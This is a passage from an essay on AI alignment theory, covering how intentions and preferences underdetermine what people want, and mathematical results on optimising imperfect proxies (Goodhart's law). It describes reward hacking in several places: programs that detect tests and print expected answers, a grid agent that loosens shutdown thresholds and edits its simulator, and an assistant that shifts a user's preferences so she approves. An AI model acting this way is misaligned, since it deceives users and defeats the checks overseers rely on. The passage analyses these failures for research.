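| Informed preferences | Books a flight on Thursday, because baggage handlers will strike on Friday and she hasn't heard |
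| Interests | Suggests the train, because she had ear surgery last week and flying could damage her hearing |
| Moral values | Books two seats, because she promised to bring her father, who cannot travel alone |

The first answer is wrong, and Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers against such literalism. The second is what most people mean by following an intention. Gabriel looks beyond it because a person can express an intention clearly and still be misinformed, irrational or cruel. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) raises the same objection to instructions and preferences.

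Revealed preferences are practical to use because a system can observe them. But people choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are about controlling or hurting others. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may learn to want little, so a system that gave them what they seemed to want would help keep them deprived. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds the example of someone who clicks on a link and gets no benefit from it. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what someone wants in an emergency, because a system will seldom have seen them in one.

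A system that follows people's informed preferences would disregard wants based on ignorance or bad reasoning, but a well-informed person can still want something vicious. A system that serves people's interests would protect them from harming themselves, but stealing may be in someone's interest and they still shouldn't do it. Using moral values addresses that problem but requires deciding whose values the system should use.

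Towards the bottom of the table, the system protects Nadia from more of her own mistakes but also makes more decisions for her. She may understand the risk to her hearing and have decided that the wedding is worth it. Gabriel favours moral principles that leave people free to direct an AI system within limits that protect others. That seems sensible, but it means that an AI system can do what its user intended and still fail.

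### What an intention leaves out

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. In her best-known example, a man moving his arm up and down is also working a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisoning the people who live there. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is filling the tank. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is not poisoning anyone intentionally.

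Nadia could answer a series of such questions. She is booking a flight to be in Vienna on Saturday, she wants to be there to see her cousin marry, and she wants to see the wedding because the two of them quarrelled last year and she would like to make peace. Her instruction mentions only the flight, but all of these descriptions fit, and they imply different actions if the cousin postpones the wedding. Someone who only wanted to see a wedding would cancel the flight, while someone who wanted to make peace might think the visit more important than before.

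Asking people why they are doing something also reveals their aims far better than it reveals what they would refuse to do. The man at the pump would never say that he is filling the tank without poisoning anybody, because poison has not crossed his mind, yet he would object to poisoning the household more strongly than he wants a full tank. Nobody could list all their objections of this kind.

According to Gabriel's summary of Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, intentions belong to larger plans, which people leave partial and fill in as they need to. Nadia has decided to go to the wedding but hasn't chosen a hotel or decided when to come home. Even a system that could read her mind perfectly would find no intention about the hotel, because she hasn't formed one. A decision she has yet to make is therefore different from a limit she has left unstated, which a system might discover.

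Normally she would make these decisions along the way, perhaps after talking to her father. A system that arranges the whole trip in four seconds removes those chances to make up her mind. Gabriel makes a similar point about fast systems, which may have to act when a person's explicit intentions give incomplete guidance.

### How people fill the gaps in contracts

Employers and customers faced this problem long before AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward with a contract. A complete contract would set out what each side receives for every action in every possible situation. People can hardly ever write one, because they fail to foresee some situations, covering the rest would cost too much, courts cannot verify certain facts, and sometimes both sides would rather wait until they know more. Even a promise to pay $200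 for 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The paper concludes that faults in a reward are routine and largely unavoidable, not just a result of careless engineering.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" discusses a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If the robot learns a route while the room is empty and someone later puts a vase of water in the way, it knocks the vase over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round the vase, because law and custom add terms to the contract. The worker would expect to pay for any damage, lose the job or at least feel ashamed. When custom leaves a matter unclear, the two sides can go to court.

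Writing more into the contract can even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may stop teaching creative problem-solving to make time for test practice, so a fixed salary can be the better contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn, and that treat condemnation as a reason against an action. Language models have made the prediction much easier, but getting a system to act on what it understands is still a problem.

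Custom also doesn't cover every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold equipment doctors urgently need for injured patients, and that the vase is sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A worker could know every relevant custom and still not know what to do. Courts can resolve such cases, but usually after the harm has occurred.

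### The man who eats cake every night

If people cannot state everything they want, perhaps a system could work it out by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for the reward that would explain a person's behaviour.

Suppose Daniel eats a slice of cake every night, although there is fruit in the kitchen. He may be rational and fond of cake. He may be weak-willed, and give in although he cares more about his health. Or he may want to sleep well and wrongly believe that sugar helps. A helpful system would find him a better baker in the first case, keep cake out of the house in the second, and correct his belief in the third.

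Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person values. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The policy π is what the person would do in every situation. An explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more watching would not help.

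Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Daniel's behaviour is therefore compatible with his loving cake, hating it or caring only about stamps.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit:

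1. Daniel wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour anyway.
2. Daniel places a value of 1 on whatever he does and 0 on everything else, and always chooses what he values most.
3. Daniel places a value of −1 on whatever he does and 0 on everything else, and always chooses what he values least.

Applying *p* to *R* in any fitting explanation gives π, so no fitting explanation can be much simpler than π itself. The three absurd explanations each consist of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the simplest possible.

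Daniel's behaviour also fits the opposite of the sensible explanation, in which the sign of everything he values is reversed and his planner reverses the signs again before he acts. If −*p* is the planner that does to *R* what *p* does to −*R*, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. This explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a Daniel who loves cake from one who hates it and always acts against his own wishes.

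The result holds only if the programming language is reasonable, since someone could invent one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because it has to include precise information about a person's biases, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. But the mirror image alone shows that simplicity will not identify what someone wants.

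It might seem that Daniel could clear this up by talking. Suppose he says every morning that he regrets the cake. Most of us would conclude that he is weak-willed. But what he says is also behaviour, which π already includes, and it is evidence of what he wants only if people tend to mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, because they concern what counts as wanting something or as choosing well, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. Three such assumptions would go a long way towards settling Daniel's case:

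- People mostly choose what they think will get them what they want, apart from a limited range of errors. This rules out the Daniel who always acts against his wishes.
- Calm plans are a better guide to what people want than choices made under temptation. If Daniel asks his wife to hide the cake, he is weak-willed.
- Choices made with the facts are a better guide than choices made without them. If Daniel stops once he learns that sugar doesn't help him sleep, he was mistaken. If he learns this, regrets nothing and has another slice, he is fond of cake.

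These are plausible assumptions, but people could reasonably dispute them. Daniel's morning regrets might express a strict upbringing more than anything he wants.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that a single principle might provide much of what is needed to infer people's intentions. The principle is that people make fairly good use of limited time and brainpower, so their mistakes should mostly be ones that save effort. A Daniel who always finds the worst option would have to think as hard as one who finds the best, so he is unlikely. The principle also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases were efficient in the conditions where people evolved. They objected that it seems extremely difficult to apply and that it wrongly treats people's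 goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

Seeing inside Daniel's head would help, but interpreting what we saw would also require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who stays in the game with a strong hand. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and think he will win. Someone who could read the procedure in her brain might see whether she was calculating odds from the cards or studying his confident manner, but they would need to know what the parts of the procedure stood for.

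The result is less damaging to the amplification argument than it may look, because it concerns a system that learns from behaviour with no assumptions about people. A language model learns from text in which people constantly explain one another, writing that she didn't mean it or that he can't help himself. A model can pick up the shared assumptions behind such remarks, and Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. But developers still have to decide whose explanations a system should trust, however intelligent the system is. That decision hardly matters for Daniel, but it matters a good deal when a system has to judge whether someone who gives away all their savings is generous, devout or ill.

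### Preferences that a system can change

So far Daniel's wants have stayed fixed while the system tried to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider wants that change. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should follow. Now suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this pleased her more than reminders to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of everything the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

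Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by letting the reward function change in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment therefore does best by converting him whenever it will interact with him for at least three steps.

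Developers could instead tell the system to follow Bob's original preferences. That works if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Following his final preferences is worse, since the system can then do anything to him as long as he ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this last option, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can then get better ratings by flattering them or sounding more authoritative than it should.

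A comparison of eight definitions of alignment found that all of them either permit influence people would object to or make the system too cautious to be much use. The most careful definition allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system at all. In one example, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Better mathematics will not remove the difficulty, because the same scores can also fit a welcome change. A child might hate practising the violin now but love it after a few months of encouragement. Many people would want a teacher to encourage the child but would not want a system to convert Bob. The difference depends on what we think of violins, conspiracy theories and the means of persuasion, none of which the scores include.

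This is a problem for the amplification argument, because a system that can change what people intend can make outcomes match intentions by changing the intentions. Alice's assistant does respond to what she wants, and she has no complaint at the end.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. It leaves out the person's reasons, which a system needs to work out what they would want in a new situation. If Nadia chose a direct flight because she was carrying a cello, a system that sees only her choice learns little about which flight she would want this weekend.

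They also deny that people always have a preference to discover. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Most training methods reduce feedback to a single number, which forces a ranking where the person has none.

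Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to such numbers for tasks like grocery shopping, travel planning or maths homework, where people usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort. They propose that an assistant with a much wider remit should instead be judged by what a good assistant would do. The people it affects would have to negotiate and agree on what that involves.

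This seems an improvement, because people who disagree about how to live can often agree about how a travel agent should behave. A good travel agent mentions the strike and doesn't lecture Nadia about her father. But people are likely to agree less about a new role that combines the work of a secretary, a doctor and a friend, and the negotiations the proposal needs for such a role have hardly begun.

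### When well-meaning people disagree

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives some idea of what those negotiations would have to deal with. It analyses answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who each wrote a few sentences on how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value.

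The low figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look. The respondents wrote whatever came to mind, and someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few came from poorer countries. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately.

The answers that contradict each other are better evidence. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% did not, and some opponents called them censorship. People even meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular truths without "political correctness". One answer about a disputed medical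 treatment could not satisfy all of them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations that people in the same project had with language models. Twelve of the models' responses made factual claims, and nine of the twelve contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how someone can sincerely ask for the truth and then reward something else.

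Separate settings for each user would resolve part of the disagreement. Many respondents wrote that a model should do certain things only on request, and users can easily choose whether it chats like a friend. Safety restrictions are harder to personalise because they often protect people other than the user.

People's aims can conflict even when their values are not opposed. Imagine an old man who lives alone with an AI assistant. His daughter asks it to tell her whenever he falls. He asks it not to worry her. His doctor wants it to get him walking every day, which makes a fall more likely. All three want what is good for him, but even if the assistant understands each of them perfectly, it still needs to know who gets to decide. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues for this reason that we should always ask for whom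 a system is aligned. A system with a well-specified objective that is open to inspection can still serve one group at another's expense.

Majority voting doesn't always produce an answer either. Suppose three doctors at a clinic have a free hour to fill. The first ranks emergencies above check-ups and check-ups above home visits. The second prefers check-ups, then home visits, then emergencies, and the third prefers home visits, then emergencies, then check-ups. Two of the three put emergencies above check-ups, two put check-ups above home visits, and two put home visits above emergencies. Whichever option an AI system chooses, two of the doctors would prefer the same alternative. The doctors can settle the matter by agreeing on a procedure, such as taking turns, but the system can't find that procedure by studying their preferences more closely.

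### How far common sense goes

An optimist can reply that people cooperate all the time without solving any of these puzzles. They ask neighbours to water their plants without first defining "intention", and this rarely goes badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight definitions but are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. Language models already settle most everyday ambiguity, and they can ask when they are unsure. A system that is unsure what people want may also have a reason to let them correct it, which is the idea behind a model called the off-switch game.

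This reply is right in most ordinary cases. It works when the person has formed an intention, other people share the limits that person left unstated, and there is time to ask or a mistake is easy to undo. Nadia's flight is such a case, since any decent system would infer that landing after the wedding defeats the purpose. AI can be useful before philosophers have defined intention.

The reply is weaker when Nadia hasn't made up her mind. The system can ask her about the hotel, but "shall I book the usual one?" will get a different answer from "where would you like to stay?", so the system helps form the intention it then carries out. The reply also doesn't address an intention that is clear but bad for her, or the case of the old man and his daughter, where everyone has already said what they want.

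It also assumes that existing customs fit new situations. Customs developed among people with roughly equal abilities. Most of us don't mind if a neighbour notices when we leave for work, and we have never needed a rule about it. We would mind very much if a system recorded the same thing for every house in the city. A system that relied on custom might treat this as acceptable, because nobody could do it before and so no custom forbids it.

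Even small misreadings of intention matter when a model has millions of users, because it will tend to make the same assumption about what each of them left unsaid. If it books flights on the assumption that people who don't mention price don't care about it, millions of people will pay a little too much. Few of them would notice, because each sees only their own booking.

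## What mathematics shows about optimising an imperfect measure

If nobody can write down everything a person wants, developers have to train AI systems on proxies. A proxy can be correlated with what people want, and the policy that maximises it may still be a bad way to get what they want. An optimist may hope that a nearly right proxy will produce nearly right outcomes, and that a more capable system will produce better ones, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this doesn't follow. Several theorems give conditions under which maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes and show how bad those outcomes can be.

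### When the measure leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

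Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

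Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses up all its resources, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the machine raises revenue and engagement equally and wastes nothing, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the site was neglecting revenue and engagement. After (5, 5, 5, 5) it does harm, most steeply at the end, where the last 1% of improvement in the proxy reduces utility by about 12%.

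Theorem 1 explains why diversity and well-being end at zero. If the process settles at a state s\*, every attribute k that the proxy omits is at its floor, so s\*ₖ = bₖ. Otherwise, the machine could lower that attribute a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes.

The loss in this example is bounded, since the site ends up less than two points below where it started. Lower floors wouldn't change that, because squaring makes an attribute of −3 use as many resources as an attribute of 3. The machine therefore frees no resources by pushing well-being below zero.

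Theorem 2 gives further conditions for unbounded loss. It states that the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every continuous and increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a value B such that bₖ < B guarantees that utility ends up no higher than u. Compactness here means, roughly, that any extreme enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The two conditions for unbounded loss are therefore that the set is compact and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

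We can change the example to meet both. Suppose each point an attribute falls below zero frees one unit of resources. If diversity and well-being have floors of −50, the machine lowers both to −50, which frees 100 units, and uses these to raise revenue and engagement from 7.07 to 10 each. Utility is then 10 + 10 − 50 − 50 = −80. With floors of −350, revenue and engagement reach 20 each and utility is −660.

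Compactness fails if trade-offs never get worse. If giving up a point of well-being always added a full point of revenue, the machine could keep trading forever and utility would stay the same. But trade-offs usually get worse, so compactness is a fairly plausible condition.

Real proxies may not ignore any attribute completely. A language model that judges a whole outcome may give some weight to well-being even if nobody listed it. Theorem 2 doesn't cover that case, and the outcome then depends on how accurate the model's judgements are.

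A proxy that covers everything can still be exploited if it gets the weights slightly wrong. Suppose people want to go north-east and the proxy rewards going north. Walking north serves both aims, but walking west-north-west takes you further north while reducing your progress north-east. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a general theorem about this problem by Joar Skalse and colleagues. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If a system can vary its policy smoothly in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equal. If it has only a finite list of policies, an imperfect but useful unhackable proxy exists except in degenerate cases. The theorem shows that a harmful direction exists, but not that training will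 find it, because a system may raise the proxy in a way that also raises the true reward, as walking due north does in the example.

### How often the measure is badly wrong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors in the measure rather than omissions. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the fraction α of options that score highest on M. For most of their results, they assume that ξ is independent of G.

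Suppose a foundation scores thousands of research proposals and funds those with the highest scores. Each score is the proposal's true worth plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A proposal that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points come from error. One that scores 8 points above average is, on average, 4 points better, and the other 4 come from error. Raising the cutoff therefore selects better proposals on average, but it also widens the average gap between their scores and their worth.

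Heavy-tailed error distributions, such as power laws, produce huge errors much more often than light-tailed ones. Suppose that worth runs from 0 to 1 and a proposal scores 10. Its error must be at least 9, so the foundation learns mostly that the scoring went badly wrong.

The highest scores can even be a bad sign. For one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power laws, a worthless proposal that passes a cutoff of 10 scores about 16.7 on average, while a perfect one scores 16. The worthless proposal needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. As the foundation raises its cutoff, the average worth of the proposals it funds rises, then falls back towards the average of all proposals. Extreme selection therefore loses the benefit of selecting, but in this case it does no worse than choosing proposals at random.

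El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting the top fraction α can backfire once α is smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1). This threshold is about 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Selection can be far narrower when errors are normally distributed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula for that case, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until someone selects more narrowly than about one in 50 billion.

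The rule of thumb is too pessimistic if worth is also heavy-tailed. In one example, it put the danger point at one in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million. If the tail of the goal is sufficiently thicker than the tail of the errors, the measure becomes an excellent guide for the highest scores. This could be true of research, where a few discoveries may be worth more than all the rest, so an extremely high score may well be deserved.

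### When the worst options get the largest errors

Specification gaming breaks the assumption of independence. When a program cheats on its tests, the cheating both raises its score and makes the program worthless.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which a measure's errors average zero and have the same variance for good and bad options, but have thicker tails for worse ones. Selecting more strictly on the measure then makes the true goal fall without limit. They also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how far recommendations would shift a user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that was best for the user. They rightly don't treat such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms.

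Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They find that dependence does little harm when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation within the selected group still falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising without limit, a case they call benign. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, raising the cutoff by one point eventually raises the goal by about 0.8 points when the two are independent, about 0.71 when their covariance is +1, and a full point when it is −1.

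They also give a heavy-tailed example in which options of low worth tend to get large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average worth of the selected options falls toward its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. Raising a high cutoff tenfold divides the average worth by about 100 for one power law and by about 1,000 for one with a lighter tail.

| Goal and errors | Effect of ever stricter selection on the goal |
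|---|---|
| Both normal, goal more variable | Keeps rising |
| Goal limited, independent exponential errors | Rises, then levels off |
| Goal limited, independent power-law errors | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Both power laws, independent, goal's tail sufficiently thicker | Keeps rising |
| Heavy-tailed errors, largest for the worst options | Can fall to its minimum or without limit |

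A score can be unsafe to optimise even if it has a maximum, and therefore no long tail. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate programs, and ten of them recognise the tests and print the expected answers. Those ten score 100% but are useless, while the best program that attempts the task scores 95%. If the developer selects the top 1%, they get only useless programs. So optimists need to show both that large errors are rare and that they don't favour bad behaviour.

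### Which errors AI systems face

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually fit a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. They also penalise the language model for moving far from its original distribution of answers, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward's errors are light-tailed, the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility as developers relax the penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the original model.

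As a rough example, suppose the original model gives some useless answer once in a billion answers, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. A new model that gives it once in a thousand answers gains about 1,000 points of average reward, though the other 999 are as good as before. The penalty for this change is very small because it depends on how much the whole distribution of answers has moved.

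Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is the best evidence here for the optimists because it concerns proxies developers use. But the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the errors in advance, and that a proxy leaves many dimensions along which errors could grow. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. However, not knowing the tail isn't evidence that it is thick. Their argument builds on the theorems but is not itself a theorem, and it is better as a reason for caution than as a prediction.

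The effect of an error also depends on which answer is scored wrongly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes errors that harm training from errors that don't. A bad answer that scores higher than the best one is an obvious danger. A bad answer with a middling score can also slow training, because the model may improve until it reaches that answer and then keep giving it for a while.

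### Specification gaming as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that specification gaming is a structural feature of optimised agents and not a bug that developers can fix. They start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should find deniable:

1. The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions.
2. An evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
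3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's resources are finite.
5. When an agent can combine tools, pairs of tools add new dimensions of quality.

They derive from the first four that the agent will put too little effort into unmeasured dimensions. The derivation also assumes that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. An unmeasured dimension gets the weight (1 − λ)wᵢ, and a measured one gets λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. Here wᵢ is how much the dimension matters to the person, rᵢ is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ, strictly between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the person's own aim, drives the agent.

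Suppose an agent writes code that should pass its tests and be easy to read, but only the tests count towards its reward. The agent maximises a weighted average of reward and true value, with weight λ on reward. Assume that the two qualities matter equally, that the reward for passing tests matches their true value, and that each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort is then best. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on tests, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99% on tests and loses about 23%. If λ is 0.1, it spends 55% on tests and loses about 0.1%. Some gaming is inevitable in this model, but when λ is small it may be too slight to matter.

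Optimists and pessimists disagree about the size of λ. Someone who thinks that pretraining and post-training give a model the person's own aim thinks that λ is close to zero. Wang and Huang assume that λ isn't exactly zero, so their proof cannot settle the dispute.

Real systems clearly meet axioms 1 and 4. They meet axiom 3 during training, though a deployed model with fixed weights may no longer respond to any evaluation. Most test suites meet axiom 2. Wang and Huang allow an exception for formal verification, in which a computer proves that software has certain properties, but someone still has to choose those properties.

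Axiom 2 is harder to apply to a judge who reads the whole piece of work and gives it one score. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension. This seems wrong, because one score can depend on every dimension. If that score matched the person's own valuation, an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the person wanted. The problem with real judges is that their scores are inaccurate.

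Wang and Huang use axiom 5 to argue that gaming gets worse as agents acquire tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the ways they interact. The arithmetic is right if a fixed share of pairs matter, but the harm doesn't necessarily grow. If there are 100 equally important qualities, the evaluation measures one, and λ stays at 0.5 with the other assumptions from the coding example, the loss is about 0.5%. That is a tenth of the loss with two qualities, because the agent still divides its effort correctly among the other 99. More tools might make gaming worse for other reasons, for instance if the reward for the measured quality grew with the task. Wang and Huang sensibly suggest testing this by giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unmeasured qualities get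 worse.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It earns this reward by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and editing the simulator. Designers can patch the loopholes they have noticed, but they can't list every loophole in advance.

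In the simplest version of the theorem, the designer must supply at least d/p bits of information, where p is the chance that the agent can attain any particular outcome and d grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, d is about 4 bits. If the agent can attain only one outcome in a million, the designer must then supply at least 4 million bits. The number is large because the designer has to mark out many safe outcomes without knowing which will be attainable.

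Four million bits is half a megabyte, a tiny fraction of the text a language model learns from. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. But their main theorem assumes that learning one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. In practice, anyone who knows that people object to one blackout can guess that they will object to the next. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, then argues that grouping won't help much because a group may be as hard to attain as each of its members. That seems doubtful for broad groups, because an agent can keep the grid running with its sensors intact far more easily than it can bring about one exact sequence of events.

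### Changing the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a proxy causes harm applies to a proxy that stays fixed. They also examine what happens if the machine can leave some attributes alone or the person can revise the proxy, and they use their website example to show what each change achieves.

If the machine must keep diversity and well-being at 7 while it optimises revenue and engagement, this prevents the harm but also any benefit, because the site has no spare resources. The designers can instead also revise the proxy in each round, so that it includes only the attribute that would gain most from extra resources and the one that would lose least from a cut, while the machine holds the others fixed. In the first round the machine trades diversity for revenue and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. In the second it trades well-being for engagement and reaches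 (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method converges on the best outcome if utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources.

If the machine can't hold the other attributes constant, people can still guarantee some improvement by revising the proxy often. The proxy has to list the attributes that matter most at the time. The machine must let people revise the proxy, and it must not waste resources or change the world too fast for people to react. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against loss is to switch it off at once.

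These conditions are demanding. The designers left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, but they need to know how well-being is changing to revise the proxy correctly. Updating helps most when people can recognise a bad result that they couldn't have described in advance.

### Stopping early and staying close

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why too much optimisation does harm. Suppose a walker should go north-east but is rewarded for going north. Walking north serves both aims until the walker reaches a wall that runs west-north-west. Following the wall then takes the walker slightly further north, but loses ground to the north-east. Similarly, training can improve both the true reward and the proxy until it reaches a limit on what is possible, then turn in a direction that improves only the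 proxy.

They tested this in small simulated worlds and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also prove that a developer can avoid the fall by stopping early, if the developer knows the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. The developer should stop when the proxy's gain per step drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. For the walker, θ is 45°, so the threshold is 71% of the maximum rate. Following the wall raises the proxy at only 38% of that rate, so the walker should stop at the wall.

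In the experiments this rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also no longer holds if the proxy is less accurate than the developer believed. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, there is always some proxy, however little information it contains, that improves on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. But a developer can't learn from the law how gently that is.

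Another approach is to keep the system close to a reference policy, which is behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a reference policy to define reward hacking. In its traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for the true reward, short commutes, when people drive normally. A policy that optimises average speed is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than ordinary human driving.

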